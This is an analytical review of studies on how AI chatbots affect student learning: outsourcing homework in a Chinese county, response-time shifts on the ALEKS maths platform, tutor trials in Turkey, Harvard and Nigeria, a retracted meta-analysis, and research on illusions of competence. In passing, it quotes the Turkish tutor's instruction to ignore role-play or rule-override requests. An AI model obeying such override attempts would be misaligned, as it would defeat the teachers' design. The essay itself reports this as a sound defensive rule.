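Strömberg and colleagues think most of the harm comes from homework outsourcing, in which pupils have AI produce the answers instead of working them out. They could not see what pupils typed into a chatbot, so they inferred outsourcing from speed. Pupils who did not use AI generally took at least 50 minutes on an assignment. The researchers classified AI users who finished in under 50 minutes as outsourcing, and those who finished in under 45 as outsourcing fully.

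By this measure, 58% of AI users were outsourcing. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, the share was 81%, and half were outsourcing fully. These pupils got very high homework marks and very low exam marks.

*The 50 percent problem*, an earlier version of Riley's article, gave the figure for full outsourcing as "approximately 50 percent of all students". Riley corrected this in the later version to half of AI users after five months. Even if half of all users eventually outsourced fully, they would make up about 40% of all pupils, since a fifth of pupils did not use AI.

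AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on their homework did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time. Some of them may have used AI only for other things, but their homework marks were higher than those of non-users, so at least some were probably using it for homework. The researchers used a short piece of algebra to argue that those pupils were not losing out either. Let *s* be the share of this group who use AI for homework, *A* their average exam score and *N* the average for everyone who does homework without AI. If the whole group's average is also *N*, then

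*N* = *sA* + (1 − *s*)*N*

and this is true only if *A* = *N*, as long as *s* is not zero.

According to Riley's earlier article, The Economist took this result to mean that AI can make learning more productive for those who use it "intelligently", and Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, pointed out that AI users did as well as or better than others once you control for study time. Riley replied that controlling for study time "erases the major findings", because AI causes the harm by leading pupils to do less work.

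Riley is right about the effect of AI on pupils as they actually use it. If a drug makes people stop exercising, comparing only those who exercise equally will hide much of its harm. But Richards's comparison helps answer a different question, whether AI does damage even when pupils keep working. The Chinese data suggest that it does little or no damage, but they don't show much benefit either. The apparent advantage for AI users who worked longest came from very few pupils, as David Strömberg told Riley. Only 20 AI users ever took 75 minutes over their homework, and each did so in only one month.

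Spending longer on homework may not protect every pupil from the loss. Strömberg and colleagues sorted users by what they did after they started using AI, and warned that the link between homework time and exam scores may not be causal. The slower workers had average exam scores before they used AI, so they were not simply the best pupils. But they may have had parents who checked their work, or known better how to learn with a chatbot, which other pupils would not learn just by spending more time on homework.

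Some of the slower workers were also just new to AI. The share of users who outsourced was 58% overall but 81% after five months, so many who worked slowly at first later sped up. A reader of Riley's earlier article noticed a second peak in the homework times of AI users, near the usual time for non-users, and wondered whether there were two kinds of user. In the paper, the second peak consists of recent starters and disappears among pupils who had used AI for longer.

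The time saved on homework can't fully explain the drop in exam scores. Pupils spent roughly 42 to 44 hours a week on learning, and AI saved them 2.2 to 2.8 of those hours, or only 5% to 6%. Strömberg and colleagues gave two plausible reasons why scores fell by so much more, though they measured neither. Practising problems may be far more useful than other kinds of study, and pupils who outsourced their weekend homework probably did the same with smaller tasks during the week.

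### Which subjects and pupils lost most

AI users lost most in social sciences such as politics and geography, where monthly exam scores fell by 27% on average. The fall was about 22% in science and mathematics, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. The ranking of subjects was very similar in the entrance exams. (Strömberg and colleagues contrasted these differences with a meta-analysis, a study that combines earlier results, which had found none between technical and language courses. The journal has retracted it, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*.)

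This ranking does not match how pupils said they used AI. In the survey, 66% used it for mathematics and 55% for English, but only 30% to 40% for any other subject. Since about 80% of pupils used AI, no more than about half of those users can have used it for politics. If all of the loss in politics came from them, they would have had to lose more than half of their marks. It seems more likely that pupils underreported their use in these subjects, or that outsourcing in one subject harmed their work in others, for example by weakening their concentration. The researchers cite work on persistence and on how skills build on each other, but they did not test either explanation. A third possibility is that something besides AI lowered these pupils' scores.

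The losses also varied between pupils:

| Group | Fall in monthly exam scores |
| --- | --- |
| Grades 7–9 | 24% |
| Grades 10–12 | 17% |
| Boys | 21.6% |
| Girls | 18.4% |
| Top third before AI | 24% |
| Bottom third before AI | 16% |
| Up to 1 hour of AI a week | 5% |
| 5 hours or more a week | 30% |

Most of the gap between boys and girls comes from boys using AI for more hours. AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils because the strong ones lost more. It has also narrowed gaps in some experiments with workers, but by helping weaker workers more.

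The losses rose steeply with hours of use, as we would expect if AI caused them. But pupils who were already struggling might also have used AI more, so this doesn't prove causation.

### Did the harm shrink, and when did it begin?

The estimated harm became smaller over time. Pupils who reached five months after starting in early 2023 had lost about 25%, compared with 16% for those who reached that point in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues followed the pupils who started in October 2022 to check whether the decline was because different kinds of pupils had started later. The harm to this group declined similarly over the years, so the researchers suggested that pupils or teachers were adapting.

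The early estimates are hard to believe. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so nobody could have used it in October. Doubao, one of the most popular tools in the survey, launched in August 2023. Strömberg and colleagues noted that AI systems were more limited at the start of the study and that some pupils got around China's ban on GPT, but they did not say which tool could have lowered pupils' exam marks by a quarter by early 2023. Some pupils may have counted an older homework app as generative AI, or got the date wrong.

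This is a smaller problem for the 20% fall in monthly exams, because most pupils started using AI much later. It matters more for the entrance exams, because the 24% and 18% losses come from pupils who said they had started by June 2023. Few people in the county used AI then, and Doubao did not yet exist.

Another problem with the claim that entrance-exam losses take two years to develop is that it rests on comparisons between different pupils. Each pupil took each exam only once, so Strömberg and colleagues compared early and late starters on the same exam. The harm may accumulate, as they argue, since these exams cover several years of material. But early starters also tended to be stronger pupils, and stronger pupils lost more, which could also explain the pattern. They acknowledged that their evidence is weaker for the entrance exams than for the monthly ones.

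### Could something else explain the fall?

The results depend on pupils correctly remembering when they started using AI. Teachers told them to look up the dates they registered for AI tools, but Strömberg and colleagues don't know how many did. If pupils reported starting later than they did, their exam scores should have begun to fall before the reported date, and the researchers found no such fall. If pupils reported starting too early, perhaps because they registered but didn't use the app at first, the effect would seem to build up more slowly than it did. That could explain part of the six-month delay but not the size of the final loss.

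Users and non-users had nearly identical scores until the month the users adopted AI, which makes it less likely that pupils turned to AI because they were already slipping. Among the pupils who took the college entrance exam in 2025, AI users and non-users had also scored almost exactly the same on the high-school entrance exam in June 2022.

A sudden problem that began when a pupil started using AI would not show up in earlier trends, though. Demombynes suggested, for example, that a child whose parents left to work elsewhere might both study less and start using a chatbot. Strömberg and colleagues answered that such large falls almost never happened without AI. Only five pupils who were not using AI saw their average scores drop by more than 20% over six months, even though most pupils in 2022 and 2023 were not using it. Demombynes accepted that sudden problems could not fully explain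 the falls and thought their role was "likely very minor", but the World Bank article concludes that the true effect could be somewhat smaller than estimated.

The homework results strengthen the researchers' answer. A pupil who falls ill or loses a parent's support may do worse in exams, but that wouldn't explain why their homework marks rose at the same time. I am still surprised that only five pupils without AI had a fall this large. Averaging across many subjects and several months smooths out bad days, but I would expect serious illness or a family crisis to affect more than five of so many teenagers.

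The comparison group was fairly small, about 5,000 pupils. Not having tried AI was unusual by June 2025, and some of these pupils may have had stricter parents or no phone. The group resembled the users in sex, family income and most other recorded characteristics. The largest difference was that 16% of users had parents in knowledge-intensive jobs, compared with 12.5% of non-users.

Strömberg and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a larger comparison group, adding pupils who had not yet started using AI but would do so later. They described the results as very similar, but all the estimates and margins of error for exams, homework scores and homework time match to two decimal places. Such a match would be very unlikely if the comparison group had changed, so this check may not have worked as intended.

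The researchers had better evidence that AI users were not affecting the comparison group. Non-users did no worse in classes where more pupils used AI. AI users' scores fell by 23% on exams that were the same across the county. This result matters because teachers might have made their own exams easier as their pupils fell behind.

Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, said the paper gives little insight into the quality of the exams. Those common exams partly address this criticism, and outside experts write and mark the entrance exams too. Henkel's other criticisms, that pupils reported their own AI use and that the platform measured homework time only indirectly, are harder to answer. For example, a pupil who opened an assignment, ate dinner and then copied the answers would appear to have worked slowly and carefully.

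None of these problems seems large enough to explain a 20% fall that coincides with better and faster homework. AI probably did serious harm to many of these pupils, though the size of that harm is less certain than the narrow margins of error suggest. This is also one study from one country, as Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn* points out. Pupils elsewhere may have less homework, or teachers who give it less weight.

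### Word problems and graphs on an American platform

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* analyzes 3.2 million attempts at practice problems on ALEKS, a maths platform with more than four million students a year. The attempts date from 2015 to 2025 and range from fifth grade to college algebra. Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, worked on the study with four employees of McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns ALEKS.

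The researchers did not know which students used AI, so they compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. Using a chatbot for a graph problem takes more effort, because the student has to read a plot and move points or lines on the screen. If students were using AI to avoid work, they should have spent less time on word problems after ChatGPT appeared, but not on graph problems.

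This is also a difference-in-differences comparison, but the comparison group is graph problems instead of pupils who never used AI. A change that affected all maths problems equally, such as weaker students joining the platform, would cancel out.

By late 2025, time on word problems had fallen sharply relative to graphs among older students:

| Age group | Change in time on word problems | 95% confidence interval |
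| --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth grade | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

The researchers estimated that the time college students spent on word problems fell steadily by 2.8% a quarter, which compounds to about 27% over eleven quarters. Jill Barshay, in FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, wrote that the time per problem went from about four minutes to less than three. Time on graph problems stayed about the same.

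An average fall of this size could occur even if only a minority of students used AI. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the times, which gives very short times extra weight. The whole decline would appear if high-school students finished about 18% of word-problem attempts in 30 seconds instead of four minutes and the other attempts took as long as before. Barshay reported that the researchers also suspect a minority of very fast answers explains the decline.

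The trends were not perfectly parallel before ChatGPT. High-school and college students had been taking slightly longer on word problems, so the later fall in time reversed the earlier trend. Adjusting for that trend makes the estimated declines larger, at 37% and 36% respectively. One of the team's statistical checks did not support the declines in study time. The team argued that this check doesn't work on data with this structure, and three other methods did support the results. They still treated the study times as supporting evidence and relied more on what happened under supervision.

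### What supervision changed

More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS test to decide which maths course new students can take. Some students take it at a test center with someone watching, and others take it at home. The researchers compared 12.2 million response times from these tests.

After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems when they worked unsupervised. It did not change when they were supervised at a test center, and the data rule out a change of more than about 3% in either direction. If students had become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker at the test center too. This is strong evidence that many were getting outside help, and a chatbot is by far the most likely source.

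To find out whether students also knew less, the researchers looked at students' second attempts at the test. Students usually take it first at home, practice on the platform and then try again for a better placement. Most questions depend on a student's previous answers, which makes scores hard to compare, but about one in 30 is chosen at random. The researchers had 6,698 answers to these random questions from supervised tests.

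Relative to the odds for graph problems, the odds of answering a word problem correctly had fallen by 25% by the end of 2025, but in unsupervised tests they had risen by 85%.

FutureEd reported that the share of these word problems students got right under supervision fell from about 80% to about 60%, and described this as a fall of roughly 25% in the odds. Those figures don't match. A score of 80% means odds of four to one, and cutting those by a quarter gives three to one, or 75%. A fall to 60% would cut the odds by more than 60%. Starting from 80%, the researchers' confidence interval ranges from almost no change to a fall to 69%, so the loss of knowledge is much less certain than the change in study time.

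The rise in unsupervised scores and the fall in supervised ones could have different causes, so the researchers went too far in arguing that only AI can explain both. Chatbots could have raised the unsupervised scores while a decline in reading skills lowered the supervised ones. Comparing word problems with graphs would not rule out a reading decline, because poor reading would affect word problems more. The team found no sign of such a decline before ChatGPT, but these data begin only in mid-2020.

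The researchers also could not follow individual students from practice to test, because the study times come from school and college courses and the test results come from a separate set of students entering college. They acknowledged that they can't show that the people who rushed their practice problems were the ones who later failed. Some of the lost knowledge may date from high school rather than from practice on ALEKS.

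### Surrender or offloading?

The team called their results evidence of cognitive surrender across a whole population. They ruled out mere offloading because students who copy a chatbot's answer to a word problem hand over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. Turning the description into an equation is most of what a word problem teaches. They also said that calculators and search engines had not caused a similar loss of knowledge, though they did not test those tools with the same method.

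Copying is a reasonable guess when a student finishes in seconds. Rismanchian told Barshay that students who used AI as a tutor should take longer over a problem. But response times can't show whether a student examined the answer before accepting it, which is what distinguishes surrender in Shaw and Nave's definition. A student who sets up an equation, asks a chatbot to solve it and checks the result is offloading, and might still finish faster than before. The fall in supervised scores makes it unlikely that most of the time saved came from such harmless use, but we can't determine the share from the data.

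### Where the two studies agree

Both teams found that students spent less time on work they could do with AI, got better results on it, and did worse when they had to work alone. Their agreement is more convincing because the studies have different weaknesses. Chinese pupils may have misremembered when they started using AI, but that could not change response times on an American platform, and a decline in American students' reading could not explain why Chinese pupils' marks began to fall after they adopted AI.

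The losses in the two studies are also closer in size than they first appear. The American figures average over all students, including those who didn't use AI, so the fairest comparison is with the 9.9% fall for the whole Chinese county. The American drop from 80% to 75% of word problems correct is a relative fall of about 6%, with a confidence interval from almost zero to about 14%.

The two studies seem to show opposite patterns by age. In China, younger pupils lost more, while on ALEKS, middle-school students changed their habits much less than older students, and fifth graders hardly changed theirs. Supervision may explain both patterns. Chinese teachers told Strömberg and colleagues that older pupils did more of their work under supervision and had less freedom to use AI. In the United States, older students do more of their work alone. Neither team measured how closely adults supervised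 homework, but the American test results show how much difference supervision can make.

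## Trials of AI tutors designed to make students think

Most AI users in the Chinese county relied on general chatbots, which give the answer to anyone who asks. Some teachers and researchers have built AI tutors that make students attempt a problem before giving them much help. Trials of these tutors can show whether AI harms learning in general or mainly when it does the student's work.

### Two chatbots in one Turkish school

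Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested both kinds of chatbot on nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey. They first released the paper as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and the journal PNAS published it in 2025.

Each class had four 90-minute sessions during the autumn term of 2023–24. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted toward pupils' grades.

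Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only during practice. Some classes had just their textbooks and notes. Others also had a plain GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT. The rest had a tutor that used the same model, but with instructions to give hints instead of answers. For each problem, teachers gave this tutor the solution and a list of common mistakes.

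| | No AI | Plain chatbot | Hint-giving tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice score | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam score, without AI | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |
| How pupils thought they did in the exam, compared with the no-AI group | | about the same | better |

(The scores for the two AI groups are adjusted for differences such as pupils' earlier marks.)

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 points out of 100 (about 0.2 SD). The estimated exam loss falls to 3.5 points in the simple comparison of averages that the researchers had planned before the trial, and rises to 6.9 points when pupils who skipped the background survey are included.

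The tutor more than doubled pupils' practice scores compared with a textbook alone, but both groups learned about the same amount. Exam scores were almost unchanged, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 2 points.

Pupils did not notice these effects. Those who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who had used the tutor thought they had done better. Both groups were also willing to give up more exam time than other pupils in return for AI help. Bastani and colleagues suggested that pupils may overvalue AI, but their willingness to give up exam time is poor evidence of this, because using a chatbot during an exam probably would raise their marks.

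### One problem, two replies

One of the practice problems for 11th graders was to find the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. Rewriting the equation as *y* = (2/3)*x* + 5/3 shows that the slope is 2/3. Parallel lines have the same slope, so the new line is

*y* − 3 = (2/3)(*x* + 2)

which simplifies to 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0.

If a pupil types "what is the answer?", the plain chatbot will usually write out a full solution, while the tutor will ask what the pupil has done so far and where they are stuck. If they haven't started, the tutor should follow the teachers' notes and ask what they know about the slopes of parallel lines. A pupil who says the slope is 2 has probably read off the number in front of *x*, and the tutor should warn them that the equation is not yet in the right form. If the pupil works out that the answer must look like 2*x*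 − 3*y* + *c* = 0, the tutor should confirm this and leave them to find *c*.

The tutor could tell pupils whether a final answer was correct, but could "in no circumstances" give them the full solution. It was also instructed to ignore requests to role-play or override its rules.

The researchers told the plain chatbot to "tutor a student" too, but they also told it to follow the student's instructions carefully, and students mostly wanted the answer. In the first session, 67% of their opening messages either copied out the problem or asked for the answer. In the fourth session, 62% still did.

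In the first session, 31% of opening messages from pupils with the tutor just repeated the problem. By the fourth, only 13% did, and the most common opening was an attempted answer. The pupils seem to have learned that copying didn't work. They had no other chatbot to use, because the laptops opened directly into the assigned one and staff watched for anyone using other websites.

### Did wrong answers cause the harm?

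The researchers asked the trial's plain GPT-4 chatbot ten times for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. Pupils may have done worse in the exam because the chatbot had taught them wrong methods.

Bastani and colleagues checked this by testing whether pupils lost most on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot often got wrong. They found no clear evidence that wrong methods had this effect, and concluded that pupils had mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch". The messages support that conclusion, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out any effect of the errors. Taken at face value, they imply that a chatbot that made no mistakes would still have lowered exam scores by 3.5 points, so errors would account for about a third of the loss.

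The plain chatbot's errors explain the practice scores much better. On problems it always solved correctly, the researchers estimate that it raised practice scores by 36 points, compared with 34 for the tutor. So the tutor's large lead in practice probably came from having the answer key, and is little evidence of how well it taught.

The answer key also makes the exam results harder to interpret. The tutor differed from the plain chatbot in both giving hints and having the solutions, and the trial didn't test either change alone. It shows that the two changes together removed most or all of the harm, but not how much each contributed.

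### Learning new physics at Harvard

The Turkish pupils used AI to practice topics a teacher had already covered. At Harvard, the physicists Greg Kestin and Kelly Miller used it to teach new material, and compared it with a class rather than with a textbook. Their trial included 194 students taking physics for life scientists in autumn 2023. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes the trial, and the researchers published the full results in 2025 as *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*.

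The trial had a crossover design. In the first week, half the students learned about one topic in class while the others learned it at home with the AI tutor, and the next week the groups swapped for a second topic. Each student learned both ways, so neither method is likely to have looked better just because its students were abler. Students with the tutor learned more in both lessons, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow, so a difference in difficulty between the topics is also unlikely to explain the result.

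The classes used "active learning" rather than ordinary lectures. Students first work on problems together, and the instructor then gives feedback and short explanations. Students averaged 3.6 on the test after these classes and 4.4 after the AI lessons. According to the Harvard Gazette, the gains with AI were about double, which implies that students started at about 2.8 and gained 0.8 points in class and 1.6 with the tutor. They also spent less time on the AI lessons and said they felt more engaged.

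According to Jill Barshay in KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, the tutor kept its replies to a few sentences, gave only one step at a time and encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Kestin supplied it with correct solutions and the feedback notes he planned to use in class. Unlike the Turkish tutor, it could eventually reveal the answer, so withholding answers completely does not seem essential.

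The reason for the difference is less clear. Kestin and Miller think students benefited from personal feedback and from working at their own pace. Miller pointed out that in a class, well-prepared students can get bored while others struggle to keep up. But good written lessons would also let students set their own pace, and the study had no group that studied the same material at home without a chatbot.

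Students took the tests immediately before and after each lesson, so the scores don't measure what they remembered at the end of term. Two lessons are also too few to tell whether students would stay engaged once the tutor was no longer new. Kestin saw the tutor as a way to introduce a topic before class and did not propose replacing classes with it. Kestin had also tried it as a homework assistant and told Barshay that it looked helpful for basic problems but not advanced ones.

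### After-school English in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, tested a longer program in nine public schools in Benin City. First-year senior secondary pupils could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions after school over six weeks in June and July 2024. They worked in pairs with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt, kept them on task and led a discussion at the end. The prompts told Copilot to act as a tutor and avoid simply giving answers. The control group had only its usual lessons.

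All the pupils then took a multiple-choice test with pencil and paper. Those who had been offered the program scored 0.31 SD higher overall. This is the best-known figure, but the test included questions about AI and digital skills, which the control group had less chance to learn. In English alone, the gain was 0.24 SD. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on their school's regular English exam, which covered more than the program had taught. That result is probably the most convincing, because nobody designed the exam around the program.

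Only 64% of pupils in the program and 50% of the control group took the final test. A gap like that can distort the comparison if, for example, less motivated pupils dropped out of one group more than the other. De Simone and colleagues calculated how large the distortion could be and found that the effect stayed positive. The overall gain fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD when they left out Idia College, the largest school, with a third of the pupils in the program. The program probably worked much better there than elsewhere. De Simone and colleagues attributed the drop to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less certain and doesn't usually halve it.

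The larger problem is that pupils in the program received up to 18 extra hours of English with a teacher present. The researchers argued that this time alone could not explain the gain, because tutoring by people has little effect in groups of about 30. That is reasonable, but they also recommended that future trials separate the effect of the chatbot from that of extra teaching time. An earlier after-school program in India, which used adaptive software that predated generative AI, raised scores by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi over four and a half months. A gain of 0.24 SD in six weeks is impressive, but it may be possible without a chatbot.

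De Simone and colleagues also equated the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. This implies that Nigerian pupils normally gain only about 0.16 SD a year, so the comparison reflects slow progress in school as well as fast progress in the program. Their projection for a full school year is harder to believe. They found that each session attended was associated with a gain of about 0.03 SD and multiplied this by 72 sessions to get 2.2 SD, which would put an average pupil ahead of about 98% of the others. This assumes that later sessions would help as much as earlier ones.

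### A retracted meta-analysis

A meta-analysis can produce a more reliable average than any one trial, but only if its studies measure the same thing. Strömberg and colleagues cited one by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University, which made the strongest case for ChatGPT when it appeared in May 2025. Wang and Fan combined 51 studies and reported an effect on learning performance of 0.867, in units close to standard deviations. An effect that large would move a student from the middle of the ranking to about the 81st percentile. Wang and Fan suggested that governments promote ChatGPT in schools and universities.

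The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, according to the trade publication GovTech. In the *Retraction Note*, the editor cited "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", which Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic had first reported, but did not say what they were. The editor also wrote that Wang and Fan had not replied to correspondence about the retraction. A published critique, *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, describes many mistakes in the data Wang and Fan took from the original studies.

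Correct data would not be enough if some studies measured assisted performance and others used unaided tests. The Turkish trial shows how much this matters. In standard deviations, its results were:

| | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain chatbot | +0.48 | −0.19 |
| Hint-giving tutor | +1.26 | −0.01 |

The average of all four numbers is +0.38, which looks like a respectable benefit even though neither chatbot improved learning in the trial. The two practice results alone average +0.87, which matches Wang and Fan's figure by coincidence. A large "learning" effect can therefore come entirely from results measured while students still had access to the AI. The retraction notice does not specify whether Wang and Fan's paper mixed the two kinds of test. De Simone and colleagues noted other weaknesses that reviewers had found in this research, including vague control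 groups and a reliance on subjective measures.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis of university students, found no significant differences in AI's effect between disciplines, chatbots, or courses of different lengths. Students did not benefit significantly more from ChatGPT-4 than from the weaker ChatGPT-3.5. This fits the idea that how teachers set up a chatbot matters more than which one they choose, since both Turkish chatbots ran on the same model. But the evidence is indirect, and a pooled average is less useful here than a single trial in which students take an exam alone.

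### How far does design decide the effect?

In *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Burns (2026) argued that AI tutors can deliver large gains if their designers follow sound teaching principles. Burns summarized four randomized trials, including the Harvard and Nigeria trials, and concluded that all four found substantial learning gains. In another of the four, from Stanford, the AI advised human tutors, whose students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic.

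The trials Burns chose give an overly favorable picture. Burns cited the Turkish trial only as a warning about dependence, but its tutor followed many of the same principles as the tutors in the other trials and did not raise exam scores. Good design may prevent harm without producing a gain.

None of the successful trials shows that the tutor's design caused the gain. To show that, researchers would have to compare a carefully designed tutor with a plain chatbot, as Bastani and colleagues did. The Harvard trial compared its tutor with a class, and the Nigerian trial compared its program with no program. An ordinary chatbot might also have done well in both trials, at least with students who wanted to learn.

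Other studies are consistent with the argument but don't test it directly. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) reports that AI helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning when its rules barred it from answering for them. It concludes that AI's value may depend less on the model than on the teaching around it. De Simone and colleagues cited a trial in Ghana that had less supervision than their own. Pupils who could study with an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week improved much more than pupils without access, with an effect size of 0.36.

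### When an ordinary chatbot is one click away

Sceptics accept that AI can teach but doubt that unsupervised students will use it to learn. Strömberg and colleagues see no conflict between their results and Harvard's. They think that the Harvard trial shows what a good tool can do for highly motivated students, but that teenagers who choose their own tools mostly have AI do their homework.

Supervision was a large part of all three main trials. In Turkey a teacher and another member of staff watched each class, in Nigeria teachers walked around the room, and at Harvard even the "at home" lessons took place at set times with someone watching over Zoom. Barshay wrote that students have often been reluctant to use computerized tutors, and that even Harvard students might not choose to use theirs regularly. Strömberg and colleagues cite research that supports this concern, from trials in rural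 China where older educational software had strong effects only when staff followed the program closely and monitored its use.

The objection is strongest for homework, where students have the most freedom. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (2025), by Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, describes instructions that make GPT-4 lead high-school students through English homework exercises and ask follow-up questions. De Simone and colleagues list this work, done in Italy, among studies that found positive effects. A teacher who assigns a conversation can at least check that the student took part, but the student can still paste the tutor's questions into a second chatbot and copy back its replies.

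A better test would give students a tutor for a whole term, leave their usual chatbots available, and compare their exam marks with those of students who had only the chatbots. It would measure how many students chose to use the tutor as well as how much they learned from it. If only the most diligent tenth used it, even an excellent tutor would barely change the average mark.

Better AI may make it harder for students to choose a tutor that asks them to think. In the Turkish trial, the tutor raised practice marks more than the plain chatbot did, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time. On problems the chatbot could solve, it raised practice marks just as much as the tutor, with less work from pupils. Newer chatbots make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so students who want a good homework mark now have less reason to use such a tutor.

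## Whether students can tell how much they have learned

The "illusion of learning" in the second half of the headline is when a student takes a chatbot's right answers as proof of their own knowledge. MIT's committee cited no research to support this idea. Most of the experiments described so far measured what people had learned. To test for an illusion, researchers also have to ask people what they think they have learned.

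### What would prove an illusion

Researchers need to compare the score each student expects on an unaided test with the score they get. They also need to do this for students who studied without AI, because people misjudge themselves even without it. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that in a 1999 study by Kruger and Dunning, the weakest quarter of students placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high.

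Suppose three classes study the same topic and take the same test without AI:

| Invented example | Expected score | Actual score | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studied without AI | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| First class with AI | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Second class with AI | 75 | 50 | 25 |

Both AI classes learned less than the class without AI, but only the second AI class shows an illusion of learning that AI could have caused. Students in the first AI class overestimated their scores by 10 points, the same as students who never used a chatbot. They know they are behind and can study more before the exam. A teacher who saw only the test scores could not tell the two AI classes apart.

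A gap between homework and exam marks doesn't prove an illusion either. Tran (2026), in *AI-Assisted Learning and the Illusion of Competence*, used data on 1,498 undergraduates at a Vietnamese university to compare the quality of their AI-assisted work with what they could show they knew on an unaided test. A student who hands in an essay that ChatGPT wrote may have a very large gap between the two and know it.

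### Why easy work feels like learning

People can't observe their own learning directly, so they partly judge it by how easy the material feels. This is often sensible, since material they know well does feel easy. But they misjudge their learning when something else is making the work easy.

The psychologists Asher Koriat and Robert Bjork wrote about "illusions of competence" in 2005. Someone studying the word pair "cheese – cheddar" expects to remember it because the connection seems obvious when they can see both words. But in the test they see only "cheese", which could just as well suggest "mouse". A chatbot's worked solution can mislead students in the same way, because following each line is much easier than solving the problem themselves.

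Elizabeth and Robert Bjork made a related distinction between how easily a person can recall something now and how firmly they have stored it. A student may be able to repeat an explanation fluently five minutes after reading it and still forget it by the next week.

Searching the internet can have a similar effect. In experiments that Matthew Fisher and colleagues published in 2015, people who had looked up explanations online, such as how a zipper works, then rated their ability to explain unrelated topics higher than people who had not searched. The search could not have taught them those topics, so the extra confidence was unjustified. Fisher's team suggested that people mistake access to information for their own knowledge.

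Difficult work can feel less useful than it is. In 2019 Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared active-learning physics classes at Harvard with polished lectures on the same material. Students learned more in the active classes but felt they had learned less. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) similarly reports that AI users who received prompts to think about their task performed better but rated the AI as less helpful.

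So there is good reason to expect that a chatbot that makes work easier will also make people overestimate how much they have learned. In a study by Kreijkes and colleagues, described in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, secondary-school pupils who relied on AI-generated notes found reading tasks easier than pupils who wrote their own, but remembered less. This fits the expectation, though pupils can find a task easy without expecting a high score on it.

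### Experiments in which confidence outran results

The most widely reported result comes from a study led by Aalto University in Finland. People answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the entrance test for American law schools. According to WBUR (2026), those who used AI scored about three points higher than those who didn't, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Normally the people who do worst overestimate themselves most, but people using ChatGPT overestimated themselves "across the board", according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account by the Finnish research institute HIIT. Paying people for accurate estimates didn't help.

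These people were judging how well they did with AI help, as were the Wharton participants whose confidence rose when they had a chatbot. Someone who thinks they and ChatGPT got 17 questions right, when they got 13, has misjudged those answers but might still have an accurate idea of how they would do alone.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) came closer to testing an illusion of learning. The researchers randomly assigned 85 people, most of them students at European universities, to one of four chatbots. One simply gave a full answer, another asked users to explain each answer back in their own words, a third raised counterarguments, and the fourth gave hints. Participants had six to eight minutes to understand an academic concept. They then rated their understanding out of 5 and answered an open question, which a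 researcher graded out of 3.

People who used the plain chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 on average and received a grade of 1.90. Those who had to explain the answers back rated theirs slightly lower, at 4.32, but received a higher grade, 2.36. The paper describes the first group as overconfident and the second as well calibrated, meaning the second group's self-ratings were close to their actual performance.

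The results are in the direction we would expect from an illusion of learning, but they are weak evidence for one. After correction for the number of comparisons, the difference in grades could be due to chance. The two scales also measure different things. A person may give themselves 5 out of 5 because they grasped the main idea, then lose marks for details they didn't know the grader wanted. Finally, the three other chatbots offered quizzes and the plain one did not, and a quiz may have shown some people what they had missed.

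Everyone in the experiment used AI. The paper says at one point that the plain-chatbot group illustrates "the difficulty of learning without AI support", but that group had AI throughout. The experiment can therefore suggest that people judge their understanding more accurately with some chatbots than with others, but it can't show that they would have judged it better with a textbook.

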